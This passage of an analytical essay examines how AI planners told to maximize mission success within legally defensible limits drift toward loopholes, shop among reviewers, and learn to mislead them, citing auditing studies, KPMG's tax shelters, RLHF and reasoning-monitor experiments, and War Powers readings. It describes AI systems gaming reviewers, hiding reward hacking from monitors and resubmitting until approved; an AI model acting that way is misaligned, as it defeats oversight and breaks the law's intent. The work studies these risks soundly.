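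The entry's main example is an early proposal by the researcher Bill Hibbard to train AI systems to make people smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces. The system would make each smile as small as possible to fit in more of them, because nothing in the goal fixes their size. The entry credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values.

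Ambiguity without optimization would be a milder problem. A system that picked at random among the things that count as smiles would sometimes choose a strange one, but a system that maximizes picks strange ones systematically because the ordinary ones score lower. Likewise, a planner that maximizes mission reward chooses a reading of the law with less legal support whenever that reading yields more reward, while a random choice among defensible readings would often land on a fairly strong one.

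The comparison is imperfect because the threshold keeps the law recognisable to some degree, while nothing in Hibbard's proposal does this for smiles. Even a reading with a 15 per cent chance has some statute, precedent or argument behind it. Optimization under the threshold therefore leads to positions that competent lawyers would call aggressive, and it reaches absurd ones only if the threshold is close to zero or the reviewer applies it badly.

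Prohibiting an extreme reading once people notice it may not help much. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why, using the example of an AI that has the goal of making people happy and plans to give them heroin. The programmers add a penalty for giving people heroin, and the AI turns to cocaine. They penalize the other prohibited drugs too, and it starts to research a new drug that is not on the list. Each time, the AI moves to the most similar option that the new rule doesn't cover.

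In the worked example, suppose the threshold is one tenth and the legislature overrules reading E. The system moves to D and loses only 5 points. If the legislature did not mention a reading slightly different from E, the system can move to that one and lose even less. For example, if a city prohibits waiting at the counter, couriers might start inspecting parcels there for damage, on the grounds that damaged parcels should not be loaded.

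Arbital lists conditions for this pattern. The system must be searching for anything that achieves the goal, so that blocking one route leads it to similar ones. There must also be too many neighbouring options for the designers to describe, and the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe is too simple to qualify, because anyone can list all the squares. Law seems to meet all of these conditions in many fields. The entry gives the example of people who keep to the letter of the law and, when a legislature outlaws a profitable scheme, often switch to a similar one that barely avoids the new rule. This explains why the running list of closed loopholes in Liu and colleagues' experiment could not put an end to loopholes, however long it grew.

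An organisation that tells a system to maximize mission success within defensible limits is building a maximizer and patching it with exceptions, since much of the law consists of prohibitions that legislatures added one at a time after something went wrong. A reader objects in the comments that nobody sensible would choose such a design, because it is hopeless from the start. The reply is that advanced systems will probably take a maximum over a large set of options at some stage, even if their designers intended something else. The two writers suspect that they may not disagree much. The objection is reasonable for AI in general, but it has less force for law, because the organisation's own instruction calls for this design.

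### When the result fails

The union result is a matter of logic, but each step from it to a real system depends on facts that may not hold.

Some goals can be met without the extra acts. If the courier's employer wants only to deliver today's 80 parcels, and an ordinary schedule does that, schedules with counter waits score no higher. A reward that stops rising once the goal is met removes much of the pressure, but not all of it. Arbital gives the example of a system that gets full marks for putting at least four buckets of water in a cauldron. The system can still raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron. A planner with a fixed number of parcels to deliver might likewise add counter waits as insurance against traffic. Even a system that accepts any plan with a chance of success above 99.9 per cent could choose the extreme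 plan over the modest one, because both qualify.

Readings may also have no single order from strict to loose, and an act's legal doubtfulness may be unrelated to its value. If E were worth only 12 in the table, the system would choose D even when E passes. The strong form of the edge result holds only if the most valuable acts are also the most doubtful. There is some reason to expect this, since legislatures mostly regulate things that people gain from doing, but it won't always be true.

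A weaker version of the claim holds without that assumption. Suppose the best reading of the law permits 1,000 schedules and looser readings permit 9,000 more, and the schedules are equally promising on average. The top schedule will depend on a looser reading about nine times in ten, because nine in ten of the schedules do. But among the schedules that depend on a looser reading, the top one is no more likely than the others to depend on the loosest.

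A more extensive search is also more likely to find a profitable doubtful reading. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a method that translates one interpretation of tax law into formal rules and simulates taxpayers' behaviour under them. The method samples only some of the possible behaviour under that interpretation, so it could miss a better scheme or a better reading. A planner has the same limitation. Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits a profitable doubtful reading. A planner that drafts ten plans has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one, while a planner that drafts 5,000 has a chance above 99 per cent. The first planner would look law-abiding in tests, but its good record would be little evidence of how it would behave with more computing power. *LegalSim* raises the same concern about court procedure, where learning agents can probe unusual cases on a scale that no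 human litigant could match.

Finally, a trained system may not maximize its reward. Training produces learned habits, which may include respect for rules. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash chose certified suppliers every time when the prompt made certification mandatory, with or without a small fine. They also did so when the prompt made certification optional but a large fine likely. A model with such habits might turn down a doubtful act that the reviewer would have approved.

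Such habits can be fragile. When a user mentioned an urgent deadline, each of the 12 models chose a certified supplier in at most 9 per cent of trials. The prompt in that test mentioned the regulation neutrally, along with the small fine, but did not separately instruct the models to obey the law. Adding a strict instruction to follow the law whatever the user asked brought Qwen back to 100 per cent, but eight of the 12 models still did significantly worse under deadline pressure. Kolt adds that it may be hard to know whether a model sees itself as bound by the law or merely behaves as if it did, because AI agents tend to find ways around the measurements people use to judge them.

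A model's tendency to avoid aggressive plans also gives limited protection if other software selects among its drafts. With enough drafts, one will be aggressive, and a planner that ranks them by mission reward will put that one at the top.

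## How favourable legal opinions are found: shopping and biased judgement

The calculations so far mostly assumed an accurate reviewer. But reviewers misjudge positions, and two lawyers can reach different estimates from the same file. A weak position can therefore pass if someone keeps asking reviewers until one errs in its favour, or if a single reviewer leans towards approval. Both have happened among auditors' clients and tax advisers, and researchers have measured some of it.

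### Asking until someone agrees

Suppose each reviewer has a probability q of approving a weak position by mistake. If n reviewers judge it independently, the chance that all of them refuse is (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one approves is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n.

| Chance that one reviewer approves | 5 reviewers | 20 reviewers | 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
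| 3% | 14% | 46% | 95% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

Better reviewers slow this process down but don't stop it. If their error rate falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, a company has to ask about 200 of them instead of 20 to have the same chance of getting a favourable opinion. That would deter a company that pays law firms by the hour, but it would be a much smaller obstacle for software that can query another model at little cost.

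Repeated asking also makes an approval weaker evidence. Suppose half of all positions are strong, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the strong ones and 10 per cent of the weak ones. If a company asks one reviewer and gets a yes, there is a 90 per cent chance that its position is strong. If it was willing to ask up to 20 and shows only a favourable answer, that chance is about 53 per cent, barely above the initial 50 per cent. The opinion letter may read the same in both cases, because it doesn't mention how many reviewers refused.

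A single AI reviewer can replace all 20. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a yes one time and a no the next. An operator can remove most of that randomness, but rewording the question may still change the verdict. The courier's employer might ask whether "waiting at the counter" counts as loading, then whether "collecting goods from the shop" does, and so on for 20 versions. If each version has an independent 10 per cent chance of approval, the formula again gives an 88 per cent chance of at least one approval. Software that revises a rejected memo and resubmits it until it passes is running the same search, even if nobody intended it to.

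Reviewers' errors are rarely fully independent, because lawyers read the same treatises and AI models learn from similar text. In the extreme case, every reviewer wrongly approves the same 10 per cent of weak positions and rejects the rest. Asking 20 reviewers then gives the same 10 per cent chance of an approval as asking one. In a milder case, suppose a fifth of weak positions each have a 40 per cent chance of approval by any one reviewer, and the rest have a 2.5 per cent chance. The average is still 10 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 20 reviewers approves is about 52 per cent, compared with 88 per cent if their errors were independent.

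That protection disappears if the planner can change its position as well as its reviewer. A perfectly consistent reviewer who wrongly approves one weak position in ten again has an 88 per cent chance of approving at least one of 20 unrelated weak positions. Shared errors also weaken a panel. With the same error rate, three independent reviewers would all approve a weak position one time in 1,000, but three who make identical errors would do so one time in ten.

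### Opinion shopping in auditing

The most extensive data on this behaviour come from auditing, where companies publish the opinions they receive. An auditor examines a company's accounts and states whether they present its finances fairly. An auditor who has serious doubts may include a warning in the opinion, for example that the company might not survive as a "going concern". Such a warning can make it harder to raise capital, so managers have a reason to look for an auditor who won't give one.

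Early studies found little sign that opinion shopping worked. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) summarises several from the 1980s and 1990s, in which companies that changed auditors after a going-concern warning were not significantly more likely to get a clean opinion from the new one.

But comparing opinions before and after a switch can hide a real gain. Suppose a company in worsening trouble has an 80 per cent chance of a warning from its current auditor and switches to one that would give it a 60 per cent chance. A healthier company that keeps its auditor also has a 60 per cent chance. Both companies are equally likely to receive a warning, so switching looks useless, even though it cut the first company's risk by 20 percentage points. The comparison also misses companies that shop for opinions by keeping their auditor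 because they expect a new one to be less lenient.

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, therefore estimated what opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite decision about whether to switch auditors. He first built a statistical model of the opinions that companies with given characteristics receive from new and from retained auditors. For each company, the model gave the probability of an unfavourable opinion if it switched and if it stayed. In his British data, the difference between these two probabilities helped to predict whether the company switched. Companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite choices.

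He repeated the exercise with American companies from 1996 to 1998 in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002). The data covered 18,445 decisions to keep an auditor and 828 dismissals. New auditors were less likely than retained ones to give an unfavourable opinion to a company that already had one, but more likely to give one to a company with a clean record. A company could therefore improve its chances of a clean opinion by switching auditors in the first case and keeping its auditor in the second, and companies tended to do so.

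By his estimate, opinion shopping motivated 142 of the dismissals, or 17 per cent. Switching lowered the predicted chance of an unfavourable opinion by about 18 percentage points on average in those cases, and raised it by nearly 2 points in the others. Across all 828 dismissals, switching lowered the chance by less than 2 points on average, which helps to explain why the earlier studies missed opinion shopping.

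The figure of 142 depends on inference about motives. Lennox counted a dismissal as opinion shopping whenever his model predicted a better opinion from the new auditor, but some of those companies may have wanted lower fees. Other details support his interpretation. The suspected shoppers dismissed their auditors an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year, when they would have had a better idea of what the old auditor was going to write, compared with 105 days for the rest. Audit committees, the board members who oversee the audit, approved 38 per cent of the suspected cases and 65 per cent of the others.

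Later American results vary by type of opinion and company. Newton and colleagues studied clients of large auditors from 2005 to 2011, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had tightened corporate reporting rules. They found no shopping to avoid going-concern warnings, but did find it for a newer kind of opinion, on whether a company's internal controls would prevent serious errors in its accounts. This shopping was most common where audit firms competed hard for clients.

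The difference may lie in how much discretion each judgement gives the auditor. A going-concern warning usually follows visible signs such as losses or missed debt payments. For internal controls, the auditor must decide whether a flaw is a "material weakness", which requires an adverse opinion, or only a "significant deficiency", which doesn't. Newton and colleagues point out that auditors can disagree about this in good faith and that clients may exploit the ambiguity. If they are right, opinion shopping works best where the standard is vague, and many legal questions are at least as vague as this one.

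Jong-Hag Choi and three co-authors studied about 3,560 financially distressed American companies and classified 57 per cent of them as shopping for going-concern opinions, according to the American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019). Sixteen per cent of the shoppers received a going-concern warning, compared with 28 per cent of the others. Among 142 companies that went bankrupt, 45 per cent of the shoppers had received clean opinions, compared with 19 per cent of the non-shoppers. Shopping fell sharply from 2004 to 2006, after a new regulator began to oversee auditors, and then returned to its earlier level.

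The 57 per cent figure probably overstates deliberate shopping. The researchers counted any decision to keep or switch auditors that matched the pattern most likely to avoid a warning, and companies would sometimes match it without considering an auditor's leniency. The gap in warnings is also partly a result of this classification. Still, whatever the managers' motives, investors in the bankrupt companies did not get a warning that would have been correct.

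A second opinion can also be better than the first. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (Chen, Francis and Hou, 2017) found that American companies avoided going-concern warnings by moving to another office of the same audit firm. But Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* reports that clients tended to choose larger offices with relevant expertise, and that these moves had more to do with bringing out better information than hiding bad news. An organisation that appeals against a reviewer's refusal may likewise have found a real mistake, so banning second opinions would block some good plans along with the bad ones.

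Whether a client switches audit firms or only partners also seems to matter. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found that companies in Spain shopped successfully for audit opinions by changing firms, but not by changing partners within a firm. Earlier work in China had found successful shopping between partners. One possible reason for the Spanish result is that partners in the same firm share training and supervision, which would make their errors more alike.

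These studies mostly concern a company choosing between its present auditor and a replacement. Changing auditors costs money, and American companies have to disclose the change publicly, including any disagreements with the auditor they dismissed. Yet shopping seems to work even with only a few attempts. A planner that queries AI reviewers in private isn't restrained by this expense or disclosure.

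### How much AI reviewers disagree

Shopping among AI reviewers can succeed only if they give different answers. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how often they do. The study used 56 rules from the principles that the AI company Anthropic had published for its Claude models. One rule, for example, was to minimise assumptions about the user that the conversation doesn't support. Five open language models were given real conversations between people and a chatbot, and each judged whether the chatbot's response complied with a given rule.

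For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. Two rules, one on equal treatment and one on desiring only humanity's benefit, led to such disagreement in more than 85 per cent of conversations.

Each judge decides whether a response complies, so when the judges disagree, at least one has found it compliant. A planner free to choose among the five judges could get approval in every disputed case. For those 20 rules, it could choose the verdict more than half the time without rewording anything.

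He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all verdicts agree and 1 when yes-or-no verdicts split evenly. With five judges, a four-to-one split gives about 0.72 and three-to-two about 0.97. They tried two ways to reduce the disagreement, both modelled on what legal systems do.

The first was to tell every judge which interpretive method to use. The researchers wrote 12 instructions based on methods that courts use, including a narrow one that keeps to the text and a broad one that looks to a rule's purpose. They used 5,000 conversations to test these on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Leaving the method open produced the highest or nearly the highest disagreement for all five rules. Many methods reduced disagreement over the rule on assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule on humanity's benefit.

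Whoever chooses the method can therefore influence the result. The researchers found cases where the same model, applying the same rule to the same response, gave opposite verdicts under the narrow and broad instructions. A planner that is allowed to tell the reviewer how to interpret the law thus has another way to shop for a favourable opinion. With no instruction, all five models leaned towards the broad method on average. A broad reading of a prohibition forbids more than a narrow one, so this leaning does not make them permissive.

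The other approach was to rewrite the rules. For this, He and colleagues had a single model judge using all 12 methods, so entropy measured how much the verdict depended on the method. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced disagreement. For five rules, average entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10 on conversations not used in the rewriting.

Some of this clarity may have come from requiring less. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revised version only forbids responses that promote or condone them. A neutral answer to a history question easily satisfies the new rule but arguably fails the old one. Two other rules changed in a similar way, from a duty to respect certain rights to a ban on infringing them. Most of the seven people who compared the selected versions saw no substantial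 change in meaning. Yet whether a rule permits neutral answers matters a good deal to a planner looking for the limit of what the rule allows. Consistent verdicts also don't guarantee the result the rule's author wanted, as He and colleagues accept.

Ideals such as benefiting humanity are vaguer than most statutes, so these rates of disagreement probably don't apply to ordinary legal questions. The experiment also compared different judges and methods, and didn't test small changes in a question's wording. It does show that when rules are vague, a panel of capable models can disagree enough to give someone shopping for a favourable opinion plenty of choice.

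### The market for tax shelter opinions

In the late 1990s, American accounting and law firms began to mass-produce favourable tax opinions. *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003), a report by the minority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes four products that the accounting firm KPMG sold to more than 350 individuals from 1997 to 2001. KPMG earned over $124 million from these products. It denied being a promoter of tax shelters, and KPMG (2003) told the subcommittee that the strategies belonged to an earlier time and a very different regulatory environment.

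Three of the products created large paper losses that buyers used to offset their real income. In one of them, BLIPS, a bank "lent" tens of millions of dollars to a shell company on terms that kept nearly all the money under the bank's control. According to an IRS analysis, 186 people used BLIPS to claim $4.4 billion in losses.

Buyers wanted an opinion letter to protect them against certain penalties. KPMG wrote a template for each product and based its clients' letters on it. It also arranged for a second letter from a law firm. Sidley Austin Brown & Wood issued hundreds of these for BLIPS and two other products, often without speaking to the client. Once the firm had a template, another letter cost almost nothing to produce and earned another fee.

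A second opinion is supposed to catch mistakes in the first. In the earlier example, where half of all positions are strong, a second independent approval would raise the chance that a position is strong from 90 to nearly 99 per cent. But KPMG and the law firm exchanged drafts of their BLIPS opinions, and the final letters contained many virtually identical paragraphs. A letter that copies another adds no evidence, so the chance would stay at 90 per cent.

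The letters also depended on the facts the advisers assumed. For BLIPS to comply with tax law, the investor needed a reasonable opportunity to make a profit before tax. KPMG's template included a statement that the client had independently reviewed the investment and believed such an opportunity existed. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that KPMG had written this statement itself, even though KPMG knew that the chance of a profit was remote. A lawyer who reasons competently from false facts can still reach the wrong result. So could an AI reviewer that relies on the planner's own description of the plan. The courier's employer could describe a driver eating lunch as "awaiting release of goods", and the reviewer would have no way to tell that this was false.

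KPMG staff also compared fees with penalties. In May 1998, Gregg Ritchie, who led one of KPMG's groups for developing shelters, wrote a memo to the head of the firm's tax practice about OPIS, the forerunner of BLIPS. *OPIS Tax Shelter Registration* (Ritchie, 1998) assumed that the law required KPMG to register OPIS with the IRS as a tax shelter. Ritchie calculated that an average deal would bring in $360,000 in fees, while the maximum penalty for failing to register would be $31,000. He added that the IRS showed little enthusiasm for enforcing the requirement and that competitors didn't register their products either. He recommended that KPMG not register OPIS.

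At those figures, the penalty would have taken less than 9 per cent of the fee even if the IRS had caught every unregistered deal. The comparison was about registration, not the quality of the legal opinions, but registering a deal would have alerted the IRS to it. A weak opinion costs its buyer little if nobody examines the tax return. KPMG had about 500 active tax products and had never registered one.

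Ritchie's estimate was badly wrong. The IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* describes a later settlement that included $100 million in civil fines for failure to register shelters and $128 million in criminal fines. The $456 million total was more than three times what KPMG said it had earned from the four products. A planner that learned only from the penalties paid by 1998 would have reached Ritchie's conclusion.

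BLIPS first had to pass a technical reviewer at KPMG, who resisted for months in 1999 while his superiors pressed for approval. A senior colleague asked whether the fees were large enough to cover the risk of lawsuits. The reviewer finally wrote that he didn't like the product but could "reluctantly live with" an opinion that it was more likely than not to succeed. KPMG did not need to find another reviewer, because this one changed his answer under pressure.

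### Advisers who lean towards the client

The BLIPS reviewer knew he had doubts, but an adviser can also sincerely come to believe that the client's position is stronger than it is. Repeated asking produces refusals that someone could in principle discover. An adviser with this bias approves the first time, so there are no refusals to find.

Experiments with tax professionals suggest that the bias can begin with the legal research. In *The Influence of Client Preferences on Tax Professionals' Search for Judicial Precedents, Subsequent Judgments and Recommendations* (1999), Cloyd and Spilker asked professionals to research a tax question for a client who wanted a particular answer. The professionals concentrated on court cases that supported that answer and then overestimated the client's chances, which affected their advice. An adviser can assess every case she reads fairly and still be too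 optimistic if she has mostly read cases on one side.

In *The Ability of Professional Standards to Mitigate Aggressive Reporting* (1995), Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson found, again with tax practitioners, that a stricter standard did little to curb aggressive advice. When the standard was vague, practitioners with a reason to please the client interpreted it leniently. A stricter standard left them less room to do this, so they interpreted the evidence more generously instead.

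A higher threshold for approval can lead an adviser to overstate the strength of a legal position. Suppose an impartial lawyer would give a position a 40 per cent chance of succeeding, and the threshold is one in three. An adviser who wants to approve it can do so honestly. If the threshold rises to 50 per cent, she must either refuse or find grounds to raise her estimate by ten percentage points. She might give too much weight to an old favourable ruling and explain away a recent unfavourable one. Her letter to the client would then meet the higher standard on paper, but it would overstate the position's chances, which have not changed.

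This weakens the comparison of thresholds in the worked example about optimization, which took each reading's chance of winning as given. In practice, the reviewer has to estimate that chance, and raising the threshold excludes doubtful readings only if the estimates don't rise with it. A higher threshold would still have some effect when the evidence is too one-sided for a generous view, since few advisers could convince themselves that a reading with a 10 per cent chance of winning has a 50 per cent chance.

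Commercial pressure gives advisers a reason to favour their clients. The American Accounting Association reports that distressed companies that shopped for a favourable audit opinion by switching auditors later had more misstatements in their accounts than companies that didn't shop, while those that shopped but kept their auditor did not. Choi and his co-authors suggest that a new auditor is easier to influence because it needs to keep the client long enough to recover its start-up costs. The companies that switch may also be the most determined to get their way, so the data can't fully separate the effect of a compliant auditor from that of a demanding client.

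### Training a system to persuade its reviewer

Training can have much the same result as commercial pressure, even though an AI reviewer has no start-up costs to recover. If designers reward the system that writes the legal arguments whenever the reviewer approves, training reinforces whatever made approval more likely, which could be a better-supported plan or a memo that leaves out the strongest opposing case.

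In the courier example, suppose the planner has already chosen a schedule that relies on waits at the counter. The memo can't change the schedule's legal merits, only how they are presented. The reviewer approves 10 per cent of memos that mention a tribunal's recent rejection of a similar argument and 30 per cent of those that omit it. Training therefore shifts the system towards omitting the ruling. It then needs six independent attempts instead of 20 for an 88 per cent chance of approval. If the system can also change the schedule, training may push it partly towards plans with better legal support, but those plans usually deliver fewer parcels.

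Wen, Zhong and colleagues demonstrated this effect with human reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward derived from people's ratings. The researchers gave people only a few minutes per item to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, people judged the model's answers correct more often, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The rate of accepting wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

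That rise is an increase in q, because it makes each reviewer more likely to approve something wrong. The reviewers had little time, and more careful ones would probably have caught more errors. But a legal check on a fast planning system may work under similar limits, especially if it reviews thousands of plans a day.

A year later, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported a related problem with an automated reviewer in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They studied a model that cheated on programming tasks by making tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote out its plan to cheat in its reasoning, where a second model, the reviewer, could read it. When the researchers penalised reasoning that the reviewer flagged, cheating fell at first. With more training, the model still cheated at a substantial rate but stopped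 mentioning it, so the reviewer had less evidence of cheating than before the penalty.

Neither experiment involved legal advice. The problem could be worse there, because a wrong legal answer is harder to identify than a program that fails. Wen and colleagues knew which answers were right, so they could measure how often people were fooled. An organisation that reviews novel legal positions often doesn't know the right answers, so it can't tell from a rising approval rate whether the plans or the memos have improved. Keeping the reviewer's verdict out of the training reward removes this pressure, though the planner can still search for plans the reviewer will approve when it drafts them.

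## How accepted readings shift what counts as defensible

Interpretive drift changes the limit of what counts as defensible, whereas optimization and opinion shopping can lead a system to a permissive reading without any change in the law or the defensibility threshold. If the courier company's software finds the argument for counter waits on its first day and relies on it for ten years, it has chosen a reading at the edge of the defensible range without changing that range.

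### A simple model of drift

Drift begins when lawyers cite an accepted reading as a precedent. When someone then proposes a looser reading, such as one that covers a ten-minute wait for a customer to come home, the reviewer asks how far it goes beyond the precedent rather than the statute.

A formula can illustrate this. Let x(t) be the distance between the best reading and the loosest reading that passes after t rounds of review. Then

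x(t+1) = (1 − ρ)x(t) + δ.

Here δ is the step the reviewer tolerates each round, and ρ is the share of the existing distance that courts, critics or successors undo. The numbers below are invented, and nobody can measure legal distance this precisely.

Suppose x starts at 0, with δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2. The distance is 0.1 after one round, 0.18 after two and 0.244 after three. It grows more slowly each round because the correction is a fifth of the distance, so it grows as the distance does. The drift levels off at 0.5, where the correction equals the step. In general it levels off at δ/ρ, so halving the rate of correction doubles the final distance. With ρ = 0, the distance grows by 0.1 every round without limit.

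Small steps can lead to a reading that the reviewer would have refused at the start. Suppose the reviewer would have rejected a jump straight to 0.3. With ρ = 0.2, the standard passes 0.3 in the fifth round, though no single step is larger than 0.1. A reviewer who measured every proposal from the statute would never accept a reading beyond 0.1, no matter how many rounds passed.

The drift levels off on the assumption that bigger departures provoke bigger corrections. If critics instead reversed a fixed 0.05 each round, the drift would continue at half speed forever.

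### "Hostilities" from Libya to the Caribbean

American lawyers have given one word in the War Powers Resolution of 1973 several meanings over 50 years. The Resolution is a domestic law that governs when the President needs approval from Congress to keep fighting. A strike that complies with it may still violate international law or other American statutes.

The President must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into "hostilities". He must withdraw them 60 days after the report unless Congress has authorised the fighting. A narrower reading of "hostilities" therefore lets him fight longer without a vote.

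Congress didn't define "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution. According to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*, the House committee behind the bill chose the word over "armed conflict" because it was somewhat broader. In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser gave Congress a much narrower working definition. The table compares these readings with two later ones. The last column is an inference from each reading's wording.

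| Reading | What counts as hostilities | Would a drone strike on a boat that can't hit back count? |
|---|---|---|
| House committee, 1973 | Fighting, or a confrontation with a clear danger of armed conflict | Yes |
| State Department, 1975 | US units actively exchanging fire with opposing units | Arguably not |
| Obama administration, 2011 | Not an operation limited in its mission, risk to US forces, risk of escalation and means | Not if all four limits applied |
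| Trump administration, 2025 (as reported) | Operations that put US personnel in harm's way | No |

In 2011 the Obama administration needed a reading that would let it continue bombing Libya after the 60 days. It adopted the theory that Bauer had helped to develop, although the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) disagreed with it. The administration gave four reasons why the operation did not amount to hostilities. American forces were playing a supporting role in a NATO mission that the UN Security Council had authorised. They faced little danger, partly because there were no ground troops. The absence of ground troops also made the conflict unlikely to escalate. Finally, the airstrikes were limited in purpose and number.

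Many members of Congress rejected this reading. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a text, with bipartisan support, stating that the Libyan operations, including drone strikes, were hostilities. The Republican Speaker of the House, John Boehner, warned Obama that he would be violating the War Powers Resolution. But Congress did not add a definition of hostilities to the statute, and no court decided whether the reading was right.

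On 2 September 2025 the Trump administration began bombing boats in the Caribbean that it said were smuggling drugs. It reported the first strike to Congress on 4 September, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on unauthorized hostilities was due to run out on 3 November. Shortly before then, the head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reportedly told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. An anonymous senior official told the *Washington Post* that even at its broadest, the Resolution had applied to "placing U.S. service-members in harm's way". The official said that most of the strikes were carried out by drones launched from naval vessels, which were too far away for the boats' crews to endanger anyone on board.

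By 2 November the United States had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people. By 30 September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo on 'Cold-Blooded Murder'*, there had been 70 strikes and at least 234 deaths.

Just Security disputes the official's argument on several grounds. Anger over Nixon's bombing of Cambodia in 1973 helped the Resolution through Congress, so it is hard to believe Congress meant to leave out airstrikes. Presidents of both parties had reported strikes launched from a safe distance as hostilities, including Clinton's missile attacks on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998 and Trump's own strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018. The administration also says it is in an armed conflict with the drug cartels, and if "hostilities" is the broader term, there cannot be an armed conflict without hostilities.

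Together, the two readings look like drift, but the evidence doesn't establish that the first led to the second. The low risk to American forces was one of four reasons in 2011, alongside a UN mandate and a limited mission, and seems to have been enough almost by itself in 2025. Just Security says the echo of Libya may be unintentional, and a lawyer could derive most of the 2025 position from the 1975 definition alone. The standard also didn't loosen steadily in between, since the Obama administration reported its 2016 strikes in Yemen as hostilities. Doing so barely constrained the administration, because the strikes ended long before any 60-day limit.

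The new reading could also make correction harder. Congress's fast-track procedures for ordering forces home apply to forces engaged in "hostilities". If distant strikes don't count as hostilities, the government can argue that the procedures don't cover them. In the model, a larger x could then reduce ρ, and the drift might not level off where the formula predicts.

### Venezuela and Iran

On 3 January 2026, American forces bombed targets in Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) had approved the plan 11 days earlier, and the department published a redacted version of the opinion on 13 January. According to Pompilio (2026), in *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*, OLC concluded that the operation would not be a "war in the constitutional sense", which only Congress can declare,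 and that the President has inherent power to order the arrest of fugitives abroad. OLC added that Maduro's alleged crimes were severe, that he would probably resist arrest, and that an attempt to seize him would fail without military help.

OLC's test for such operations developed from its 1994 opinion about sending troops to Haiti. The operation must serve a national interest, and its nature, scope and duration must fall short of war. Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* compares how OLC applied this test in three cases. OLC approved ground troops in Haiti partly because no bombardment would prepare the way for them. It approved a bombardment in Libya partly because no ground invasion would follow. The Venezuela plan involved both, and OLC relied on the two earlier opinions to approve it.

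Each precedent differed from the new plan by one feature, so the plan could look like a modest extension of any of them. But that difference was part of the reason each precedent was approved. A reviewer who compares a plan with its nearest precedent can miss this, because the comparison shows how much the two share but not why their differences mattered.

OLC also changed how it treated the risk of escalation. Its opinion on the 2018 strikes in Syria treated careful planning to avoid escalation as a point in the operation's favour. In 2025 its lawyers asked what would happen if many Americans died or Venezuela fell into civil unrest, and officials assured them that there was no contingency plan for either. The lawyers concluded that without such a plan, these possibilities did not make the operation a war. Just Security points out that this gives policymakers a reason not to plan for such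 outcomes.

In *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'*, Maurer (2026) objects that OLC explained what the Constitution allows by citing its own opinions on Libya and Syria, without discussing the Constitution's text or any court decision. He summarizes the reasoning as a claim that it is lawful now because OLC said it was lawful before. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without concern for whether they are true.

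OLC has reason to follow its earlier opinions because agencies need consistent advice. Under the 2010 guidance, its lawyers are to seek the best understanding of the law, but also to give past opinions "great weight". Maurer accepts that they should cite relevant opinions, but he objects that here the earlier opinions replaced the legal sources that should have supported them. In the model, this corresponds to measuring from the last precedent instead of the statute.

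The collection of precedents is also one-sided, because OLC typically writes an opinion when it approves a use of force and seldom when it refuses. Its opinions list factors for and against but set few firm limits. Just Security warns that each opinion can therefore build on the last toward permitting more force. According to Executive Functions' *Does It Matter That the Administration Prepared a Legal Opinion on Venezuela?*, these precedents have expanded under presidents of both parties, and the list of national interests that can justify force has no clear end.

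By early March 2026 the United States was also at war with Iran. Just Security's analysis, written as that war began, reports that the administration had not yet given any legal justification for it. At that stage the war was another example of a president using force on his own authority, which later lawyers might cite as practice, but it did not add a new reading of the law.

### The secret opinion on the boat strikes

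The government has kept secret a separate OLC opinion on the boat strikes. That opinion may or may not contain the reading of "hostilities", which became public through press reports of a briefing. It is dated 5 September 2025, three days after the first strike, according to *Opinion & Order* by Engelmayer (2026), the judge in a lawsuit over its release. In their 2004 principles, the former OLC lawyers warned that lawyers who give advice after the government has acted face strong pressure to defend what it did.

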